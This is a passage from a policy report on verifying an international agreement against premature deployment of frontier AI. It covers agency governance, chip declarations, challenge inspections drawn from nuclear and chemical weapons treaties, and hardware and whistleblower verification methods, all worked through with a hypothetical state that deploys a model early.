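In November 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a very different structure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. The two would have to agree on every proactive decision, including each short-notice inspection, and either could veto decisions of the technical body. Other states could join the council later or attend its discussions by invitation.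 Scher and colleagues say this structure reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to consent.

Either version could fail. The United States and China might refuse to join a body in which thirteen other governments could help outvote them. But if each can block inspections of itself, the agency is useless in the case that matters most. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by supporting the two countries' own intelligence gathering, so neither would depend on the agency alone. A compromise might let the secretariat start routine checks without a vote and require the council's approval only for more intrusive ones.

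### Rivals checking each other

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify what those companies were doing, without a global regulator.

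According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, on the forum GreaterWrong, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops for a time. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Because most of the research would be public, foreign inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal, which avoids much of the problem that led Trager and colleagues to keep international staff out.

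Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and settle problems as they arose, without having to trust each other fully. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The costs look manageable. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

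The plan has a gap when it comes to verifying deployment dates. Kokotajlo wants research to be almost completely transparent but treats serving customers separately, because people's conversations with an AI should stay private. State A's breach on day 50 consists of serving customers, so inspectors would need a way to confirm which model was answering without reading the answers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a low-tech approach called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They would almost certainly notice a release to 20 million users, and might hear about it weeks beforehand. The arrangement would also let a rival country's officials read nearly everything the company writes.

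The main objection is that governments might not accept any of this. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, criticises the plan for imagining that an alarmed president could quickly compel the laboratories, negotiate mutual inspections and bind the country for a decade. Friedman also notes that China's support for international AI safety comes with strong commitments to sovereignty. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20%.

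Other countries would have a further reason for concern. If only Americans and Chinese inspect each other, Kenya or Brazil would learn of a breach only if the United States or China chose to disclose it. The United States might keep quiet about an early Chinese deployment in exchange for a tariff concession, and China could do the same. Chennery and colleagues suggest that near-term agreements should rely on governments overseeing laboratories directly, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. That order seems realistic, provided the early agreements require inspectors to keep records that the inspectorate could later use.

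### Whether the agency should belong to the UN

Prime Minister Støre of Norway compared the institution in the September appeal to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). President Stubb of Finland would also prefer a new agency like the IAEA within the UN framework. But according to the Greek news site Enikos, Stubb told Politico that the question of a UN link should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of it. Enikos read this as an allusion to President Trump's scepticism about the UN. In the same interview, Støre said he hoped the G7 and G20 groups of large economies would take up the work, since they are more focused than the UN.

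The best argument for the UN is that nearly every state already belongs to it, so even a country with no AI industry would have a vote and some claim to see the results. China has said it wants the UN to be the main channel. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the appeal. An agency within the UN would also have established rules on staff, immunities and contributions.

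The objections go beyond Trump. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to run. Their interests diverge more on AI, and one of them might use inspections to study a rival's best companies. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether their organisation should be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Accascina answers that the IAEA looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before it opened. The parallel is imperfect, because IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly check states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have the most to inspect in the most powerful states.

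The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since the IAEA is separate from the UN Secretariat. It has its own statute, members, governing board and budget, and an agreement sets out its relationship with the UN. The chemical weapons organisation has a similar arrangement. An AI agency could begin as an independent body, perhaps with only a dozen members, and sign such an agreement with the UN later. It would have less legitimacy at first, but the United States could join without putting the UN in charge.

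### Keeping inspectors apart from the states that vote

The governing council is made up of governments, which have interests besides the truth about State A's model. One may want a trade deal with State A, and another may be planning an early deployment of its own. If council members could edit the inspectors' report, they could bargain over what happened as well as how to respond. Treaties therefore usually have a professional staff establish the facts and leave the response to the member states. The council can still decide to do nothing, but only after it has received the evidence.

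The separation also limits who sees a developer's secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA began using information from national intelligence services. According to Trager and colleagues, it restricted this material to a few staff, had them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep technical details within a small group of staff and send the council only its conclusions, with enough evidence to support them.

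The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its director-general and inspectors to take instructions from any government. Their independence also depends on who employs them. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent and paid by governments, and it lost much of its credibility in 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. The UN hired the next commission's inspectors as its own staff.

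Formal independence does not always protect the head of an agency. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the chemical weapons organisation, about a year into his second term. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the decision unlawful. MIRI's two-thirds rule for recall would not have saved him if abstentions didn't count. A director-general who hopes for reappointment also has a reason to avoid offending council members, so a single longer term would be safer than a renewable one.

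### Pay, terms and money

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear inspectors, but an AI inspector could earn several times as much by moving to a developer.

Raising inspectors' pay would be harder if the agency were part of the UN, because the UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, which in practice has been the American one. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, roughly twice the entire budget of the chemical weapons organisation. That is small compared with the cost of building frontier AI, but finance ministries would compare it with what other international officials earn. The agency could pay market rates to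 a few dozen specialists and ordinary salaries to the people who check records, seals and dates, since that work requires less knowledge of machine learning.

The agency could also borrow engineers from the developers for a year or two. The engineers would have current skills, but they would be inspecting their former and future employers, or those employers' competitors. The agency would need to keep them off cases involving either, and perhaps pay them for a waiting period before they returned to the industry.

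The chemical weapons organisation limits most staff to seven years' service, which keeps any group from becoming entrenched and gives more countries a turn. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit drives experienced people out, and advise an AI agency to learn from this. A seven-year limit might do less harm in AI, where technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, but inspectors also learn how companies hide things, and that knowledge lasts longer. Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body could elect staff for limited terms with regional quotas. This fits poorly with their view that a permanent, independent secretariat makes an organisation more credible, since elected inspectors would owe their jobs to the states they inspect. If the director-general appointed staff under regional quotas instead, the agency would have a similar regional balance with less political control.

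Funding creates a similar dependence. MIRI's draft would base each state's contribution on the UN scale, within a minimum and a maximum, and let states give extra money for safety research. On the current UN scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, so the two states with the most to inspect could each remove about a fifth of the agency's income by refusing to pay. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 after UNESCO's members admitted Palestine. The agency could instead charge developers a fee for each model notified, but its income would fall whenever the industry slowed down. Having the parties pay several years in advance would probably be better, because a government angry about one report could not then stop the next inspection by withholding money.

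## Declarations, intelligence and inspections

Before inspectors can check which model State A's developer is running, they have to know where State A's chips are. The inspectorate would start with a list of the data centres that hold them and then try to verify it. The method comes largely from nuclear safeguards, the system by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what it has, inspectors visit to check, and analysts compare the declaration with information from elsewhere. When the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain it, and if the explanation is unconvincing, it asks to go and look.

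### What a state would declare

State A's declaration would list every data centre above an agreed size, with its location, owner, power supply, and number and type of AI chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a "Hardware Inventory Report" that would also cover servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Developers or data centre operators would file this report confidentially with a central authority. The report's nuclear counterpart is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and exact location.

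Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, because a chip can carry a serial number, whereas nuclear inspectors have to measure powders and gases, always with some error. Suppose State A had 500,000 chips on 1 January, bought 120,000 during the year and scrapped or exported 20,000. It should have 600,000 on 31 December. If inspectors count 585,000, State A has to explain where the other 15,000 went. The IAEA does a similar calculation for nuclear material.

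Annual declarations would be too slow, because an entire 90-day hold period could pass between two reports. States with the IAEA's stricter type of agreement must report formally once a year, but Krawec notes that some voluntarily report every quarter or month. An AI treaty should probably make monthly reports compulsory.

The drafters would also have to decide how large a data centre must be for the treaty to cover it. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites to catch forbidden training. The case for a low limit is stronger for deployment than for training, since copies of a finished model run independently and don't need to be in the same building.

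### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is there, and complete if it lists everything it should. Correctness is much easier to check, and inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If 1% of the chips on State A's list are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300), whether the list has 100,000 chips or a million. But sampling the list can't establish that it is complete, because it can't reveal a chip that State A never listed.

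A state can leave a great deal out of its declaration, as Syria did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which it gave up the next year for destruction abroad. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, as Guldogan (2026) reports in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open in September, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026).

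The inspectors had suspected for years that the list was incomplete, but they made these discoveries only after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and its successor let them in. An AI inspectorate could likewise be fairly sure that a state has undeclared chips but not know where they are.

Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a hidden data centre may be hard to spot. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Alternatively, a chip could help to prove its location by answering signals from several servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the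 key could fake them.

Their report is two years old, but its practical advice still holds. MIRI's *Summary*, which updated it in March 2026, says states could start counting chips in person almost immediately, while remote location checks still need better protection against tampering. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also found workable approaches and argued that research now would make later agreements cheaper and reduce security concerns. The hardest task may be the initial inventory, because companies have already bought millions of chips and nobody kept the sales records with a treaty in mind.

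### Which nuclear tools carry over

The IAEA draws on what states report, what its own inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports and tips from governments. For each of 24 IAEA tools, Krawec looked for an equivalent for AI models and one for compute. Krawec rated these equivalents, taking into account technical difficulty, the institutions required, political interest and how soon work could start. Krawec discusses three of the tools at length.

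| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public material on nuclear activity | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information that states do not have to give | Developers publish compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

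These ratings describe what people could do today, without a treaty. The inventory rates low because no international body has the power to demand one. A deployment treaty would create such a body, so the low rating is not a reason to leave the inventory out.

Public information is likely to be more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA's software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day and tags each with a country and a facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. A similar database would almost certainly pick up State A's release, because somebody would write about a model that 20 million people had started using. It would help much less if State A's developer or army used the model in secret. Krawec concedes that coverage would be incomplete, but points out that independent researchers could build the database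 without any government's consent.

The voluntary scheme is a weaker fit. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they might disclose more to avoid legislation. But a company that plans to deploy early is unlikely to disclose that plan voluntarily.

Many of the other tools depend on measuring nuclear material and have no good equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of uranium handled there years before. Chips and models leave no such trace in a room after their owner moves them. But cameras and seals should work about as well on a rack of chips as on a container of spent fuel.

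### Sales, electricity and satellites

To test whether a declaration is complete, analysts need figures that the declaring state did not supply. Chip makers' sales records would show roughly how many chips went to State A. Analysts can also check electricity use, since 100,000 current AI chips and their cooling need well over 100 megawatts. Satellites can photograph new buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and Krawec suggests studying whether radar and heat images could show how much energy a data centre uses. These sources can reveal a large site that State A left off its list, but not which model is running there, or even whether the site is used for AI rather than other computing, such as weather forecasting.

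*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need the suspected state's permission, special rules on hardware, or hardly any access. The methods target unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, which do not include an early release from a data centre that State A had properly declared.

The methods that need hardly any access are mostly what arms control treaties call national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals interception. They are awkward to use in a treaty with many members because few states have good ones. According to FAS's *Article IV*, some governments in the test-ban negotiations wanted to rule out inspection requests based on such intelligence because they expected the states with the best tools to use them selectively. They did not succeed, and the *Comprehensive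 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) lets a party rely on technical information from its own intelligence, provided its collection respected international law and other states' sovereignty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in their database that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty protecting such monitoring would be new, but the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which is open to every state, already forbids its parties to interfere with each other's national technical means. That precedent is limited because the treaty has never entered into force.

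An inspectorate should treat intelligence from treaty parties as a lead to check. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents passed on by the United States that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and found that they were forgeries. An AI inspectorate would get tips from governments whose companies compete with the accused developer, so it would need its own analysts who can say when a tip is wrong.

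### Asking before visiting

Most gaps in a chip declaration will have ordinary explanations, such as a late delivery or a typing error. Existing treaties encourage parties to ask questions before they demand an inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can send a question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, and the other state then has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the party can ask for a further one, and the council may have experts look into the matter. If the concern remains after 60 days, the party can request a special session of all the members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows only 48 hours for an answer. That would suit an AI treaty better, because State A acted 40 days early and a ten-day wait would take up a quarter of that time.

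France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used the chemical weapons procedure on 5 March 2026. They had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in prison with epibatidine, a rare toxin, and Britain's ambassador urged Russia to answer their questions fully (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline, and France sent the council a further note about the exchange on 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). Even when a deadline makes a government reply, the reply may not be informative.

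The Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) found that the test-ban treaty's procedure for questions had received far less attention than its monitoring stations and on-site inspections. An AI treaty body could prepare for such questions by agreeing in advance which records a state must produce for each kind of gap. For missing chips, these might be delivery notes, export papers and proof that the chips were scrapped.

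### Routine, special and challenge inspections

Routine inspections are visits, usually scheduled, to sites that a state has declared. They make up nearly all the work of existing agencies. The chemical weapons organisation carried out about 6,600 of them between 1997 and 2017.

A special inspection is an extra visit that the IAEA can request when the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. The IAEA has rarely requested one. In February 1993 it asked to visit two sites in North Korea, and the next month North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

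A challenge inspection starts with another party's suspicion and can cover any site, declared or not. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both allow such inspections, which the test-ban treaty calls on-site inspections, but their rules differ a good deal.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request one | Any party | Any party |
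| Evidence required | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical intelligence, or both |
| Council's role | Can stop the inspection within 12 hours, by three quarters of all members | Must approve it within 96 hours, by at least 30 votes |
| Grounds for stopping it | The request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty | Any, since members need only withhold their votes |
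| Notice before the team arrives | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
| Arrival | As soon as possible | Within six days of the request |
| If the request is abusive | The council considers charging the requesting state | The state may have to pay, and may lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council for a time |

The voting rule on inspections matters most. The chemical weapons council has 41 members, and 31 must vote against an inspection to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The test-ban council would have 51 members, and 22 of them could block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. A powerful state would find it far easier to arrange 22 abstentions than 31 votes against. Most inspections under an AI treaty would concern two very powerful states, so the chemical weapons rule is the better one to copy, but those two states would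 have to accept it.

Either procedure would be quick enough for State A, which could hardly remove thousands of chips within about a week without anyone noticing. If another party requested an inspection on day 52, the test-ban rules would bring a team to State A by day 58. Under the chemical weapons rules, the team might arrive by day 54, but State A would then have 24 hours to propose a different perimeter for the site. If the two sides still disagreed 72 hours after the team reached that perimeter, State A's version would become final. State A must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so they would be inside by about day 58. The software on the chips can change in minutes, so an inspection is better evidence of what hardware a site has than of what it was running the week before.

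### Why nobody has used the chemical weapons rules

When Masterson (2021) wrote *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, the chemical weapons organisation had held exercises but had never carried out a real challenge inspection. In March 2026, the five European governments also chose to ask questions rather than request an inspection. The United States never asked for an inspection in Iran, even though it repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention.

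One reason is the fear of finding nothing. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, warned that if inspectors went into Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the organisation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) quotes Holgate but argues that the risk is worth taking. Her worry is reasonable, though, since the accused state has some warning and can shrink the area that inspectors see. In 2017 Syria cited security when it told inspectors to postpone a visit to its Barzah research centre, and they got in 38 days after first giving notice. That was not a challenge inspection, but a government that wanted to delay one could also cite security.

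Requesting a challenge inspection also has diplomatic drawbacks. The requesting government is accusing another of breaking its word, and even an innocent government may take offence and make the visit as difficult as it can. The accuser has to give the information behind its concern, which may expose an intelligence source. It also has to trust the inspectorate. In February 2002 John Bolton, then a US under-secretary of state, said Washington was considering requesting challenge inspections, but another official had doubts about the management of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as Brugger reported in *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. Member states dismissed the organisation's director-general, José Bustani, two months later.

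Powerful states can also use force instead of requesting an inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites in Syria after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. One of the sites was Barzah, where inspectors had reported nothing suspicious the previous November. Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to target a building had enough to request an inspection of it.

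Disuse makes all of this worse, because the first request would now be a major diplomatic event. Disuse may also have weakened deterrence. Masterson suggests that the lack of precedent may have led the Assad government to think it could keep and use chemical weapons at little risk. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by giving each party a yearly quota of short-notice visits, which it could use without accusing anyone. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 visits a year to the other's declared bases. They made more than 300 before the pandemic halted the visits in 2020, and few made the news.

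### Managed access

Inspectors in a data centre may see things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as customers' names or a new network design. Managed access lets the site hide these while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff may remove papers, cover equipment, and offer the inspectors a random choice of rooms instead of the whole building. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. The convention also requires the inspectors' final report to assess how much access and cooperation they got, so there will be a record if a state hides too much.

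The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for protecting secrets during inspections should work well for counting chips. State A could cover the customers' names and the cables, and the inspectors could pick 20 rows out of 400 and read the serial numbers. The rules work less well for finding out what the chips are doing. They allow the inspected state to log off computer systems, which is harmless in a chemical plant but in a data centre would shut down the computing that the inspectors came to check. An AI treaty would need its own list of permitted measures, and governments would have to try it out first. For the chemical convention, Britain tested ways of protecting secrets in trial inspections at its own government sites, and 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection of a large, complex facility, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Conduct Challenge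 Inspections Under Chemical Weapons Convention*.

The US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* explains that officials would first ask a private site's owner for consent to a challenge inspection. If the owner refuses, American law requires a criminal search warrant. The 1998 act that put the convention into US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, though the convention gives no right of refusal. Most American AI chips are in private data centres, and a president could call inspecting nearly any of these centres a threat to national security. The treaty should therefore oblige each state to pass a law on inspectors' access before it becomes a party.

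### Article X of the MIRI draft

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty covers both intelligence and challenge inspections. Each party must use its national technical means to check on the others. It may not interfere with the others' means or deliberately conceal its activities from them. A division of the secretariat would receive the information they gather and protect any secrets in it.

Whistleblowers are the draft's other main source of information. Parties would have to protect employees, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with their families. A contract that forbade such reports would be void, parties would have to offer whistleblowers asylum, and mistreating one would itself break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart also thought whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective. Both seem particularly suited to detecting early deployment,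 since hundreds of employees would know the date of a release. But an engineer in a police state risks much more than one in a democracy, so the inspectorate would probably learn more about open societies than closed ones.

Under *Article X*, a party or the secretariat's analysts can bring a suspicion to the Executive Council, which decides by simple majority whether to order a challenge inspection. If it approves, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, though the council can change that limit by majority vote.

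This is much faster than the 108 hours allowed in chemical weapons inspections, and a limit as high as 20 suggests that the drafters expect states to use the procedure. The inspected party and the party that called for the inspection must both approve the inspectors, which could cause trouble. Under the draft, the secretariat would keep lists of approved inspectors, but this would help only if each government had to approve enough names when it joined. Otherwise a government under suspicion could keep rejecting them. It is also unclear who approves the team on the accusing side when the secretariat's analysts, rather than a party, raised the case.

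### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let some inspections start without a state requesting them. They observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. They propose a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any information operators volunteer. An unusual pattern in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

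The proposed network is based partly on the test-ban treaty, which has a planned system of 337 monitoring facilities. Under that treaty, a suspicious signal leads to an inspection only if a party requests one and wins 30 votes. Triggering inspections automatically would therefore be new, and would take away a decision that governments have always kept for themselves.

False alarms are the main technical risk, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work. Suppose the network checks 2,000 data centres every week, or 104,000 checks a year, and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. Inspectors would face 104 false alarms a year. If there were two real violations and the network caught both, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine. Most of the data centres would be in a couple of countries, so visits to investigate the alarms could soon exceed MIRI's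 limit of 20 per party. Governments might also stop taking the alarms seriously. Making ordinary fluctuations ten times less likely to set off the trigger would cut the false alarms to about ten a year, but the network might then miss one of the violations.

It would be better if an alarm automatically triggered a question, but triggered an inspection only if a second source supported it. If the second source were wrong once in 100 times, and its errors were independent of the network's, only about one of the 104 false alarms each year would lead to an inspection. In practice, the errors would often coincide. A heatwave, for example, raises a data centre's power use and also makes it look hotter from space.

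Such triggers would be more useful for finding undeclared data centres than for catching early deployment. A busy data centre uses much the same power whichever model it runs. If State A's developer moved its customers from an old model to the new one on day 50, the power and export figures might hardly change.

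## Checking what a data centre is running

Inspectors could detect State A's public release on day 50 without special equipment, by opening an account as any customer would. The company's announcement and first invoices would establish the date.

The announcement and invoices would not show which model file was answering the public's requests. The developer might run the new model under the old one's name, or send it only one request in twenty, and claim it had merely improved the old model. Inspectors could put several hundred questions to the public service and have an approved evaluator put the same questions to the file that State A notified on day 0. Models' outputs are partly random, so the answers wouldn't match word for word, but a close resemblance over enough questions would be hard to explain if the service were not using that file.

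Use inside a company or a government is much harder to detect. Suppose that on day 1 the developer uses 20,000 chips to run the model for its own engineers, or the army does the same for its planners. Nobody announces it, and the model has no outside users. State A has declared the building, and its electricity use looks normal. Inspectors then have to get evidence from the computing itself or from people who know about it.

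*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, suggests allowing data centres to run only models on an approved list, even for internal use. In State A's case, the new model's fingerprint would be added to the list on day 90. Until then, the model could run only on the declared testing chips, so inspectors would have to tell tests from real work only on those chips.

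### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to sort the available methods into six layers, three that use hardware and three that use people. They call each one a layer because, if fully built, it could verify compliance on its own. This standard is demanding because the layer would have to show that State A had described its declared computing accurately, that its known data centres did no other computing, and that it had no hidden data centres.

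| Layer | What it could reveal about State A | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which model a chip loaded, from the chip's own log | Some features are common, but not secure against a hostile state | Somebody may have tampered with the chip |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared model | Small pilots | Installation is difficult, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
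| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that State A left out of its records | Early development | They can't identify a model by themselves |
| Whistleblower programmes | The date of first use and who ordered it | Could start now | Staff may be loyal or frightened |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Orders, messages and internal records | Already in use | Other states can't easily check it |

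The first layer would show most directly what a data centre is running. A chip with secure boot starts only with software that carries an approved signature. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, protects data while the chip is working on it and can provide evidence of what code is running. But the inspectorate would be relying on a machine that belongs to the state it is inspecting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, doubts that confidential computing can protect secrets against every state's capabilities. Cankaya would abandon the idea of chips that both sides trust. Researchers have hidden a fault in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, leaving no extra circuitry to find. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with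 extremely simple chips.

Taps and sensors work from outside the chip, so inspectors can add them to existing data centres. A power meter can show that the chips did more work than State A declared. If State A's records account for only 70% of the computing estimated from the meter readings, the inspectorate can ask about the other 30%. The inspectorate also needs some trusted computers to rerun a sample of the declared work and check the records.

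The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. The value of whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 employees knew that the model was in use and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% (1 − 0.99^200). With ten employees it would be under 10%, and lower still in practice because a government would choose them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing programmes to be narrow in scope and to keep reports out of public view, which should make them easier for governments to accept.

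Inspectors could interview engineers separately about what they worked on in a given week and compare the answers. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. A state that got used to testing its AI engineers for treaty violations could easily start testing them for political opinions.

Combining the layers helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Suppose taps, whistleblowers and intelligence would each miss a violation 30% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a government that orders the cheating can make them fail together, since the same security service may vet the staff and guard the rooms where the taps are. Inspectors can also use one layer to decide where to apply another. A whistleblower who contacts them on day 70 could tell them which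 building and which afternoon to examine, if someone has kept records from that afternoon.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people could offer some assurance fairly soon, so a deployment treaty that took effect in 2027 would have to depend mostly on those.

### What existing hardware can verify

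Harack compared what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Harack deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers would be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could also verify agreements to share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks, if the sharing state can tolerate the risk of misuse. Harack judges that rules on what data centres compute, including one that sets a deployment date, are not verifiable today but would be after the five years. A system for detecting AI emergencies from computing activity is not verifiable today but might be later.

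AI in weapons and other mobile devices with sensitive uses remains largely unverifiable. Harack rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years. An army would have to let foreigners examine equipment that it might use against them, and it can move that equipment at any time. This gap matters less for a deployment treaty as long as frontier models need data centres, but it would matter a lot if State A could load a frontier model into a drone.

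In one scheme that Harack considers workable, states would install simple monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential calculations. Cankaya proposes a similar scheme, but would run the confidential calculations in a small sealed room inside each monitored data centre.

### Following one request through an audit

Suppose someone in Nairobi types a question on day 50 and State A's new model answers it. The inspectorate and State A have already divided the data centre into units of perhaps a few hundred chips, and all traffic into or out of each unit must pass through monitored optical fibres.

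The question and the answer travel along one of these fibres as light. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, copies the light onto a second path. Cankaya chose splitters because they contain no electronics, so either side can examine one under a microscope and be fairly sure that it only copies the light.

On the second path, the inspectorate's device computes a fingerprint of each slice of traffic, using the same kind of hash that State A used for the model file. The device doesn't interpret the traffic or find where the question begins. It sends the inspectorate only the fingerprints. State A computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the device sent anything else. State A also retransmits the device's signal through its own equipment, because a hostile device could hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. The device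 gets a copy of the retransmitted signal so it can check that State A hasn't altered the fingerprints.

State A keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a list describing each stretch of traffic. For example, it might record that the approved old model answered the question from Nairobi.

Weeks later the inspectorate picks some fingerprints at random, including this one, and State A has to supply the traffic behind them. It can't substitute a cleaned-up version, because that would have a different fingerprint. The traffic goes into the sealed room, which holds at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers. State A trusts one group, the inspectorate trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each group checks the traffic against the fingerprint, runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded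 answer. A verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree.

If State A tries to hide the early deployment by naming the old model, the recomputed answer will differ from the recorded one. If it admits that the new model answered, the computers will detect that the model is not on the approved list. If it can't or won't produce the traffic, it fails the audit without any recomputation.

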